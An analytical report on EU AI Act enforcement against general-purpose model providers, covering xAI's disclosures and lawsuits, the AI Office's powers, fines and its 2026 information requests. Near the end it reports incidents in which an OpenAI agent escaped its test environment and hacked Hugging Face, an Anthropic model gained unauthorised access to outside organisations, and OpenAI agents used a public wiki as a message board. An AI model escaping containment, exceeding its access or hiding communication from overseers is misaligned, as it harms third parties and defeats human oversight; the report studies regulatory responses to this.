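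xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) carries the date 8 July, six days before xAI placed the model on the EU market. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, describes it as xAI's first summary for the EU. The model falls into the template's largest size band for text, images, audio and video. For text, that means more than 10 trillion tokens. The top bands have no upper limit, so they can group together models of very different sizes, as Maynard notes.

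xAI followed with xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026), for a speech model it released on 29 July, and with xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6*. The update explains that xAI made Grok 4.6 by training Grok 4.5 further, partly on anonymised data from people's work in Cursor, a programming tool. A reader can therefore see what xAI added between versions, which Meta's summary for Muse Spark does not show.

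The summaries also indicate what xAI's alternative proof on copyright has to cover. For Grok 4.5, xAI reported using all six source categories in the template, including material crawled from the web. Its image data included artworks and pictures from the social network X. A photographer can learn from this that xAI used pictures from X, but not whether it used a particular photograph. To prove compliance, xAI would have to show the AI Office how it finds opt-outs in crawled material and handles data from third parties.

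Two publishers and a group of authors are suing the companies behind Grok in the United States, alleging that the companies trained it on pirated books, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. The claims are unproven and concern American law. But according to Recital 106 of the AI Act, a provider needs a policy on EU copyright wherever it trains its models, so proof of large-scale piracy would make it hard for xAI to present its policy as adequate.

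### The lawsuit over California's disclosure law

xAI set out its objections to public disclosure most fully in a case against California. The state's law AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on twelve topics, including its sources, its size and whether it contains copyrighted material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. In Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company calls the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap.

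According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, xAI's three arguments are that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, destroys its property by making it reveal trade secrets, and is too vague.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal considered the summaries commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly than political speech. California therefore had to show that the law directly serves a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but not a likelihood. xAI also argued that the law was vague because it doesn't define "dataset",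 but Bernal observed that the company used the word with ease throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November 2026. As Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret that it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

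The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, but legal experts told Transformer that a broad ruling in xAI's favour could endanger SB 53 and similar state laws. xAI wants the judges to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. A campaigner whose organisation supports California thought that xAI would probably lose. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also supports the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a less strict test to laws requiring accurate information about products.

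None of this is evidence that xAI has broken EU law. A company may challenge a law in court, and the First Amendment has no bearing on the AI Act. xAI published a California disclosure while suing, and then published its European summaries, so it appears to disclose when a law requires it to.

xAI's California lawsuit is not a particularly good explanation for its refusal to sign the Transparency chapter. The documents covered by that chapter are not meant for the public, and xAI must publish a training-data summary whether or not it signs. xAI's positions on vagueness are also somewhat in tension. In California, it objects that a list of twelve topics leaves it guessing what else to disclose, yet in Europe it declined a chapter with five defined copyright measures and must instead meet an undefined test of adequacy.

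### Who is bound after the merger with SpaceX

xAI merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in early 2026. Five months later it took the name SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

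The duties under the Act belong to the provider, so a new owner or brand does not remove them. The Grok 4.5 and voice summaries, both dated after the first name change, still list the provider as xAI LLC of Palo Alto, with a representative in Tallinn, Estonia. A footnote in the Grok 4.6 update describes the provider as "formerly known as xAI LLC", which suggests that the same legal entity continues under a new name, with the same duties.

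The position under the Code is slightly less certain, because the Commission lists the signatory only as "xAI", without identifying the legal entity. If xAI LLC signed, its signature and its opt-out from the other two chapters should continue under the new name. The Commission still listed the partial signature in September 2026.

The result would differ if SpaceX moved the Grok models to another subsidiary that released them under its own name. That subsidiary would be a new provider with all the duties of the Act from its first release, but it would not have signed any chapter. Unless it signed the safety chapter, it would also have to prove compliance with Article 55 by alternative means.

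## What the AI Office can do, since August 2026, when proof falls short

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from a provider, evaluate its model, request changes and impose fines, mostly through the AI Office. To see how these powers work together, suppose Northmere, the invented non-signatory from the worked example, had filed a much thinner compliance report. On manipulation, Northmere states only that its own staff tested the model and found the risk acceptable. On copyright, it admits that its crawler reads only robots.txt and gives no date for fixing this.

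### Talks before any formal step

An official who doubts the report will probably start by talking to the provider. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an answer published by the European Commission's help desk, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice. The Office has held these dialogues since 2025 and expects to intensify them, keeping its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

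Under the Act, the AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" before requesting information, access to a model or corrective measures. The Act does not define the term, and a provider has no right to such a dialogue.

Northmere could end the matter at this stage by sending its test transcripts, showing that its testers were qualified and fixing the crawler. Signatories have the same conversations, but a signatory with a systemic-risk model has already filed a framework and a model report, so the official knows more from the start.

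The doubt can also come from outside the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview of the enforcement rules, a company that builds Northmere's model into a product can lodge a complaint, and national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers. The scientific panel can issue an alert, after which the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool, so an employee who knows the tests were poor can report it.

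### The request for information

If the talks fail, the Commission can use Article 91 of the AI Act to formally request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

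Northmere can reply directly or through its EU representative or a lawyer, but it remains responsible for any errors a lawyer makes. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. It may also be able to refuse to answer some questions. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and documents but may not force a company to admit an infringement. The same limit presumably applies here, although it is hard to reconcile with a law that requires Northmere to demonstrate its own compliance.

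Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for failing to comply with any request for information under Article 91. Mätzler reports that the first requests, in August 2026, were headed "Simple request for information". That title may make a reply seem optional, because in EU competition law a company can leave a "simple request" unanswered without risking a fine, and the Commission needs a formal decision to compel a reply. The AI Act makes no such distinction.

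Signatories can receive these requests too, though perhaps fewer. They can answer many of the questions by citing reports they have already filed, whereas Northmere may have to write its explanation from scratch.

### Evaluation of the model

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate any general-purpose model, after consulting the AI Board, if the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient" to assess compliance. The AI Office does not need evidence that the model is dangerous. If Northmere answers with two paragraphs and no transcripts, that alone can justify an evaluation. For models with systemic risk, the AI Office can also conduct an evaluation to investigate the risk itself, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

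The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines. The Commission must specify what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. It can ask for:

- the source code and the model's parameters;
- the infrastructure on which the model runs;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is working.

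The access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also require Northmere to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. These powers are far-reaching for a company that keeps its parameters secret. The draft already included access to parameters and hosting infrastructure, as the law firm CMS noted.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether they have had contracts with Northmere or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they learn confidential. Northmere can object that an expert lacks the required independence or expertise. It can also challenge the access decision before the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

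An evaluation will not settle everything in dispute. Experts can rerun the manipulation tests, but they can learn little from testing the model about which opt-outs the crawler ignored, so on copyright the Commission will depend mainly on documents. Some safety questions are also matters of judgement. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, which counted a refusal as a success on the assumption that the model was able to do the task but unwilling. This was a choice about which error to prefer, and better access would not show whether it was right. Nor would better access settle how large a safety margin Northmere should add because nobody independent tested for manipulation.

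The AI Office can evaluate signatories on the same legal grounds. A detailed report, whether from a signatory or from Northmere, makes it harder for the Office to say that it has insufficient information.

### Requests for measures, up to withdrawal

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to:

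- comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about one;
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

These are requests in name only, because a provider that fails to comply risks a fine.

Under its power to secure compliance with Article 53, the Commission could ask Northmere to make its crawler recognise other machine-readable opt-outs. It would not have to evaluate the model first.

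The Commission would find it harder to make Northmere improve its manipulation tests, because the power to request compliance does not mention Article 55, which sets the safety duties. The Commission can request mitigation only if an evaluation raises serious concern. If experts find that the model is not particularly manipulative, there will be no such concern, however poor Northmere's proof was. The Commission could still fine Northmere for breaching Article 55, but it would have no obvious basis for ordering better tests.

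Article 93 sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model. On a literal reading, the Commission could take Northmere's model off the market more easily than it could ask for a new safeguard. The general principle of proportionality makes that unlikely, and the Commission describes withdrawal as a last resort. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI has signed the whole Code, so signing does not exempt a provider from this power.

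A recall would work against Northmere, which runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off for EU customers. It would achieve much less against a developer that had published its model's parameters, because anyone who had downloaded them would still have a copy.

In urgent cases, the procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and, at first sight, an infringement. This power is open to legal challenge because the Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. They authorise the Commission only to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A provider could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it restrict a model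 and that the regulation only lets it do so sooner.

### Commitments that become binding

Northmere can try to avoid a request for measures by offering mitigation measures itself during the structured dialogue. When the provider of a model with systemic risk makes such an offer, the Commission may make the measures binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can settle an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the rules.

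Northmere might promise to have outside experts test each new version for manipulation and to hold back any version that exceeds an agreed limit. Signatories make a similar commitment under the Code, but they can withdraw at any time. Northmere could not withdraw from a binding decision, so a company that stayed out of the Code to keep its freedom could end up with a stricter version of one of the Code's measures.

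The Commission could reopen the closed proceedings if Northmere broke its binding commitment or had supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks had changed significantly. Article 101 does not list breaking a binding commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so to fine Northmere, the Commission would have to rely on the original breach or argue that the commitment counts as a measure requested under Article 93.

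This route covers only systemic risks, so Northmere could not use it for the crawler, and a provider without a systemic-risk model could not use it at all.

### Fines, and what they punish

The European Commission's *Article 101* gives four grounds for a fine. A provider must, intentionally or negligently, have:

- infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
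- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

Fines for substantive breaches and fines for bad answers are therefore independent. Suppose Northmere's tests were excellent but it left out transcripts that the Commission had requested. The Commission could fine it for the incomplete answer even though its model was safe. If Northmere instead answered fully and honestly, and the answer showed that it had never tested for manipulation, the Commission could not fine it for the answer but could fine it for breaching Article 55. An honest account of a weak measure is thus safer than a vague one, because vagueness can add a second ground for a fine without removing the first.

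Both kinds of fine have the same ceiling, and Article 101 has no lower tier for withholding information or access. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for this, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures match a different article, which covers misleading national authorities and testing bodies.

#### Is a failure to prove compliance a breach?

The consequences are less clear if Northmere's measures are adequate but it has not shown that they are. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require a provider outside the Code to "demonstrate" adequate means, and Article 101 punishes infringements of the relevant provisions without listing those provisions. The Future of Life Institute considers it highly plausible that they include procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model or appointing an EU representative. It does not discuss the duty to demonstrate, but its reasoning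 seems to extend to that duty.

There are decent arguments on the other side. It is hard to name the day on which Northmere broke the duty to demonstrate compliance, because that duty has no prescribed form and, unlike the duty to notify the Commission within two weeks, no deadline. One can also read the two paragraphs as rules about how to prove that a provider has met its other duties. In competition law, the Commission has to prove an infringement before it can impose a fine. If the EU courts applied that rule here, a gap in Northmere's report would not be enough to prove that its tests were inadequate.

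The word "shall" makes the first reading somewhat stronger, but the Commission does not have to decide whether the thin report is itself a breach. It can treat the report as a reason to send Northmere a request that lists the missing evidence and sets a deadline. If Northmere fails to answer, the Commission can fine it for that. If the answer shows that the tests were inadequate, the Commission has evidence of a breach of Article 55(1).

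#### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the maximum for any provider with a lower turnover is €15 million.

| Provider | Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer (invented) | €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million |
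| Northmere (invented) | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| A company of Alphabet's size | Over €300 billion | Over €9 billion | Over €9 billion |

The figure for Alphabet, Google's parent company, comes from Christoph. The small developer is much more exposed relative to its size, because its maximum fine is 37.5% of its annual turnover. The Act's general penalty rules cap fines for small companies at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 does not. A small developer would have to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate.

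Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers", which leaves unclear whether the whole group's turnover counts when a provider belongs to a group. The provider of Muse Spark, for example, is Meta's Irish subsidiary. In data protection cases, the Court of Justice has used the turnover of the whole group, but data protection law refers to "undertakings", a term that can cover a parent company and its subsidiaries together. The Commission will presumably argue that group turnover should count under the AI Act too.

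Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which build up until a company complies, but it does not clearly empower the Commission to impose them on model providers. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the Omnibus created a daily penalty for certain AI systems. These include systems that run on their provider's own model. A company like Meta or xAI could therefore face daily penalties over its chatbot but perhaps only a single fine over the model behind it.

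#### What lowers the fine

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. Signing makes a legal difference at this stage, because a signatory that has carried out the relevant measures can ask for a lower fine.

Northmere has no commitments under the Code, but binding commitments made under Article 93 count in the same way. It can therefore gain a comparable advantage late in the process by offering commitments that the Commission accepts. This option is not available for a copyright breach, because Article 93 commitments concern only systemic risk.

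Signing the Code might also count against a company. If a signatory promised outside testing and knowingly skipped it, the Commission could use the promise to show that the company knew what was expected, making it hard to deny negligence.

### The procedure for a fine

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission adopted the procedural rules on 20 July 2026, and they entered into force on 10 August. The enforcement powers had begun eight days earlier.

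The Commission must send Northmere its preliminary findings before it can fine the company. Northmere then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. That is not long for a dispute about dozens of measures, and replying will be much easier for a company that has already finished its gap analysis.

Northmere can see the Commission's file only after it receives the findings. It gets the documents that the findings cite, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Normally only its outside lawyers and experts can read the full file, apart from internal Commission documents, and they may not share what they learn with Northmere's own engineers. If the AI Office had compared Northmere's tests with a rival's confidential reports, those engineers, who are best able to rebut the comparison, might never see it in full.

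The Commission has five years from the day a continuing breach ends to impose a fine. Each investigative step, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time spent in court. If Northmere ended a breach in March 2027 and received a request for information in February 2030, the Commission would have until February 2035. Further steps could extend that to March 2037. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and that period can also restart.

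Northmere can appeal, but the EU courts can raise a fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

Rijo describes a separate draft from October 2026 with similar rules on limitation periods and file access. It covers the AI systems that the Omnibus placed under the AI Office's supervision, not models. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

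### How much the AI Office can check

The AI Office has a small staff to enforce these rules. Before its enforcement powers began, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people.

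Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Fortune (2026) reported 38 additional people, probably from the same recruitment. The new posts would bring the two units to about 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Christoph also warned that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models.

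The AI Office has been slow to fill senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it still lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. Mätzler reports that it has since appointed the adviser.

These numbers probably matter more to a company like Northmere than the ceiling on fines. A request for information takes the AI Office little effort, but an evaluation occupies scarce specialists for weeks, so the Office will probably reserve evaluations for the most capable models and the most worrying gaps. A small non-signatory with a thin report may hear nothing for years, but the five-year limitation period does not start while the gap remains open.

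## From informal contact to formal requests: how providers have been treated, August 2025 to December 2026

In July 2025 the Commission warned that providers outside the Code might receive more requests for information than signatories, but it could not send binding requests until August 2026. Since then it has sent requests to more than 30 companies. It has named only two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, and both have signed the whole Code.

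### The year without powers

Between August 2025 and August 2026, a company that released a new model had to prepare all the documents the Act requires, but the AI Office could only ask for them. The Commission said in a text carried by EUbusiness in July 2025 that it would spend the year working closely with providers, "in particular those who adhere to" the Code. Signatories were therefore to get more help from the AI Office than other providers.

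Mätzler, whose firm represents providers from outside the EU, recalls supervision that year as very cooperative. Companies were supposed to use the time to check whether their models counted as general-purpose or had systemic risk, draft their documentation and appoint a representative.

Access to models also depended on goodwill. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model. In June 2026, as Pisonero Hernández reported, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that information requests and, where necessary, access would become mandatory in August. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen.

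Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to deal with dangerous models during the gap by relying on alerts from the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission believed an alert would let the Office assess a model's risks even without its full powers. But it appointed the experts only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. For about ten of the twelve months, no panel could raise an alert, and the AI Office depended largely on what companies chose to tell it.

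### The Signatory Taskforce

According to the European Commission's page on the Code, signatories also set up their own forum, the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Its rules of procedure and list of members are in a document called the Vademecum.

The Commission describes the Taskforce as a body of signatories, so Meta presumably has no seat. xAI's status is less obvious because it signed only the safety chapter. It has a clear interest in discussions of that chapter but little in those on the copyright chapter, which it rejected.

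A seat is useful because the Code leaves much open to interpretation. For instance, signatories must give outside evaluators "adequate" access and time. A company unsure what that means for a new kind of model can raise the question in a meeting with the AI Office, its future inspector. A non-signatory can ask the Office too, but it must do so alone, and it doesn't hear what the Office tells other companies.

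The Taskforce does not decide whether anyone complies with the Act. It probably makes the AI Office more familiar with Taskforce members' staff and practices, which affected whom the Office chose to write to.

### Training-data summaries before enforcement

The informal approach worked poorly for the training-data summary, the one document that anyone can check. When the Commission presented the template in July 2025, it promised a comprehensive overview of the data used to train each model, including a list of the main data collections. The overview was to help copyright holders exercise their rights, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

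A year later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had supplied only sparse information or none. In the first week of enforcement, the AI Accountability Lab counted 39 assessed summaries and 20 missing ones. By December its list of missing summaries had grown to 46 models, although new releases and a longer search could explain much of the increase.

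Signing the Code did not predict whether a provider had published its training-content summaries. Meta, which had not signed, used the Commission's template for Muse Spark, while the signatories Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all had models on the Lab's December list of missing summaries.

Some summaries are missing because older models have a later deadline. According to Virkkunen, some companies also ignored the AI Office's informal questions about copyright, which the later deadline doesn't excuse.

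### The requests of 24 August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. That date fits Virkkunen's interview with Euractiv, published two days later, in which she said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

One set of questions went to some developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety. The Commission wanted to know how they protect their models and the physical infrastructure, mainly to prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked:

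- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

On 9 October Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The Commission had already raised these topics when it announced the start of enforcement. Its press release, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, cited European cybersecurity and AI acting outside human control as risks that had recently drawn public attention.

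A non-signatory would find the question about outside evaluators awkward. If it gave them no access, it would have to defend its internal tests, as Northmere did with its tests for manipulation.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Cornelißen quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier telling the news agency Agence Europe that the questions concerned "copyright and transparency issues".

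#### Conflicting accounts

Press accounts differ on which questions the 30-odd companies received. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story, describes all of them as answering questions on safety, with questions on copyright following later. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), based on an interview with the German news agency dpa, gives the figure for safety and copyright together.

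| Account | Safety questions | Copyright questions |
|---|---|---|
| Euractiv, 26 August | Some developers of the most advanced models | More than 30 companies |
| Dunya News, 10 October | More than 30 companies | Later; no number |
| Inside IT, 12 October | Part of a total of more than 30 companies | Part of the same total |
| Mätzler, 2 December | Extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models | Not described separately |

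Euractiv's version is the most plausible. It comes from an interview in the week of the requests and already mentions the copyright questions, so those can't have followed much later. The Reuters version could be right only if more than 30 companies had models advanced enough for the safety questions. In July 2025 the chairs of the safety chapter expected only five to 15 providers to have safety duties. That number may have grown since, but probably not to more than 30. The Reuters story also misstates the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, when the ceiling for model providers is 3%.

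Inside IT and Mätzler can both be right if the AI Office sent one batch of letters, all with general questions and some with an extra part on Article 55. "More than 30" would then be the total number of recipients.

#### What happens if a company doesn't answer

According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a new one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. This two-step process would explain the heading "Simple request for information". But Article 101 itself allows a fine after the first request, so the second chance, if the Commission really offers one, is at its discretion and companies can't count on it.

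### How the Commission chose the recipients

Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of advanced models did not receive the safety questions because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them in recent months. She said the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Regnier's account is similar. According to Cornelißen, he told Agence Europe that the requests had gone mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

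Neither mentioned the Code as a criterion. On Virkkunen's account, the copyright questions would have gone to a signatory with no training-data summary, but not to a non-signatory that had a complete summary and regularly answered emails. This fits the Commission's explanation in 2025 that it might ask non-signatories for more information because it knew less about them.

The Commission described these criteria itself, though, and nobody outside it can check whether it followed them. "Very close dialogue" is also a matter of judgement. An official may well count regular meetings with a company in the Signatory Taskforce as close dialogue, while a non-signatory would have to hold its own meetings to be seen the same way.

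### How many recipients had not signed

The Commission's list very probably had 22 names when the requests went out, counting the 21 full signatories and xAI. "More than 30" means at least 31 companies. Even if the AI Office wrote to every company on the list, some recipients were not on it:

31 recipients − 22 listed companies = 9

At least nine recipients had apparently signed no part of the Code. Counting xAI, at least ten had apparently not signed the Copyright chapter.

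The true number is probably higher, since the minimum is right only if the AI Office wrote to all 22, including those that had published summaries and answered its informal questions. If it wrote to none of them, all 31 recipients were outsiders.

The minimum of nine is uncertain. It falls to one if the eight companies that had disappeared from the list since April were still signatories in August. If the Commission counted letters rather than companies, a developer that received both sets of questions would count twice, and there could be no minimum at all.

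Even an exact count of requests wouldn't show that outsiders face closer scrutiny, because nobody has published the number of providers outside the Code. Suppose 21 outsiders and ten of the 22 listed signatories received a request from the AI Office. If there are 30 outsiders, 70% of them received one, compared with 45% of the signatories. If there are 100, only 21% did, less than half the rate for signatories.

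### OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's incidents

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies were in contact with the Commission. In September, the Commission still would not say whether either had received a formal request.

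In another incident, OpenAI's agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this publicly on 5 September, and two days later the Commission told Reuters that the company had filed an incident report. According to Cornelißen, Regnier refused to say when the report had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. Regnier did say that a report is "not just a tick-box" and has to be precise about the measures the company plans to take.

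In October, Virkkunen confirmed in the dpa interview that the Commission had requested information from both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report, they had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

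It isn't clear whether those requests were part of the August batch. They look more like a later step, because Virkkunen said in August that companies in close dialogue were left out, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably fit that description. If so, their good relations with the AI Office delayed the requests by a few weeks.

#### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the two incidents, according to Constantin. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and both incidents happened in tests. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire life, which the Commission believes begins well before release.

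The text more clearly supports the lawyers' argument where a company was testing a model it had not yet released. The argument is weaker for a model already on sale, and weaker still if the test revealed a danger that the released version shares.

Signatories are in a worse position than non-signatories to use the exemption. Under the safety chapter they promise to manage risk throughout a model's life, including during development, so OpenAI would be disputing the Commission's right to ask about something OpenAI has promised to do. A non-signatory such as Meta has made no such promise and could raise the objection more easily.

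#### The November questions

In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. By its own account, it asked about all instances in which their models had breached containment, whether these had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Because it asked about "all instances", the request also covered any incidents that had never become public.

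According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur, besides past incidents, the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This issue affects every developer of such models, but no other company is known to have received the question.

The scientific panel helped write the questions. It had held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Its members include specialists in these risks, so a company that gives a vague technical answer now has to expect outside experts to notice, even if the AI Office is short of staff.

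No non-signatory is publicly known to have faced questions this detailed. The Commission was asking about two well-publicised incidents and would have had good reason to ask a company outside the Code the same questions, so this doesn't show that it was harder on signatories.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Nobody has publicly identified Meta or xAI as a recipient. Euractiv asked Meta and four signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral) whether the Commission had contacted them. None of the five replied immediately, so Meta's silence is not evidence either way.

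Under Virkkunen's criteria, neither company seems to have been an obvious target for the copyright questions, because both had published a training-data summary in July 2026. xAI was the more likely target, because its summary for Grok Code Fast 1 was probably overdue. Either company could also have received the questions for ignoring an informal approach, which outsiders wouldn't know about.

Under the criteria, Meta is more likely than xAI to have received the safety questions, because xAI has to file regular safety reports under the chapter it signed. If Muse Spark counts as one of the most advanced models and Meta had little contact with the AI Office, Meta should have received them. But Meta may have been in close contact with the office throughout, since the Commission's offer of informal cooperation was open to everyone.

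Chinese developers are the only providers outside the Code known to have received requests, and they are known only as a group. Virkkunen confirmed in October that the Commission had requested information from several Chinese companies, which she didn't name. She also told Reuters that the most capable models come from the United States and China. The Commission's list of signatories included no Chinese developer in September, so these companies had very probably not signed.

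Several Chinese developers probably met the criterion for the copyright questions, because by early August the AI Accountability Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer. By December it had found summaries from three more. Formal requests in late August would explain the new summaries, but none of the three companies is confirmed to have received one.

### Whether signing made a difference

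Signing the code may have protected companies from formal requests in August more than Virkkunen's criteria suggest. The Commission had promised to work most closely with signatories, chaired their Taskforce, and then sent no formal requests to companies with which it was in close dialogue. If companies usually enter that dialogue by signing, then signing reduced the number of formal requests, even though no official checked who had signed.

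The evidence for this is incomplete. We would need to know how many outsiders had been in close dialogue with the AI Office and whether it spared them formal requests too. If it did, the dialogue was the deciding factor. If it sent them requests anyway, the reason was probably, at least in part, that they had not signed. A list of recipients would let us begin to compare the two groups, but the Commission has refused to publish one.

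The comparison would still be difficult, because signatories differ from outsiders in other ways. They include most of the largest American developers, whose models are the most capable and whose accidents make the news. An outsider with a small model may hear nothing from the AI Office because its model is harmless, and OpenAI may hear a lot because its agents broke into Hugging Face, so these cases would give little evidence of how signing the Code affects a provider's treatment.

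The known facts fit an AI Office that writes to companies when something has gone wrong, a document is missing or nobody answers, though signing the Code could still bring a modest advantage. I would read the record differently if a signatory had escaped questions after an incident, or if a provider with complete documents had received a request for no apparent reason other than being outside the Code, but no such case is public.

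A company outside the Code should publish its training-data summary on the Commission's template, answer informal questions, and tell the AI Office how it handles safety before the Office asks. These steps take fairly little effort, and a company that followed them would not have triggered any of the criteria that Virkkunen described in August.

### After the answers

Virkkunen said on 9 October that she was assessing the companies' responses. By early December the Commission had not announced any evaluation of a model under its new powers, any request for corrective measures or any fine. It had briefed the scientific panel on its first enforcement actions but had not made the details public.

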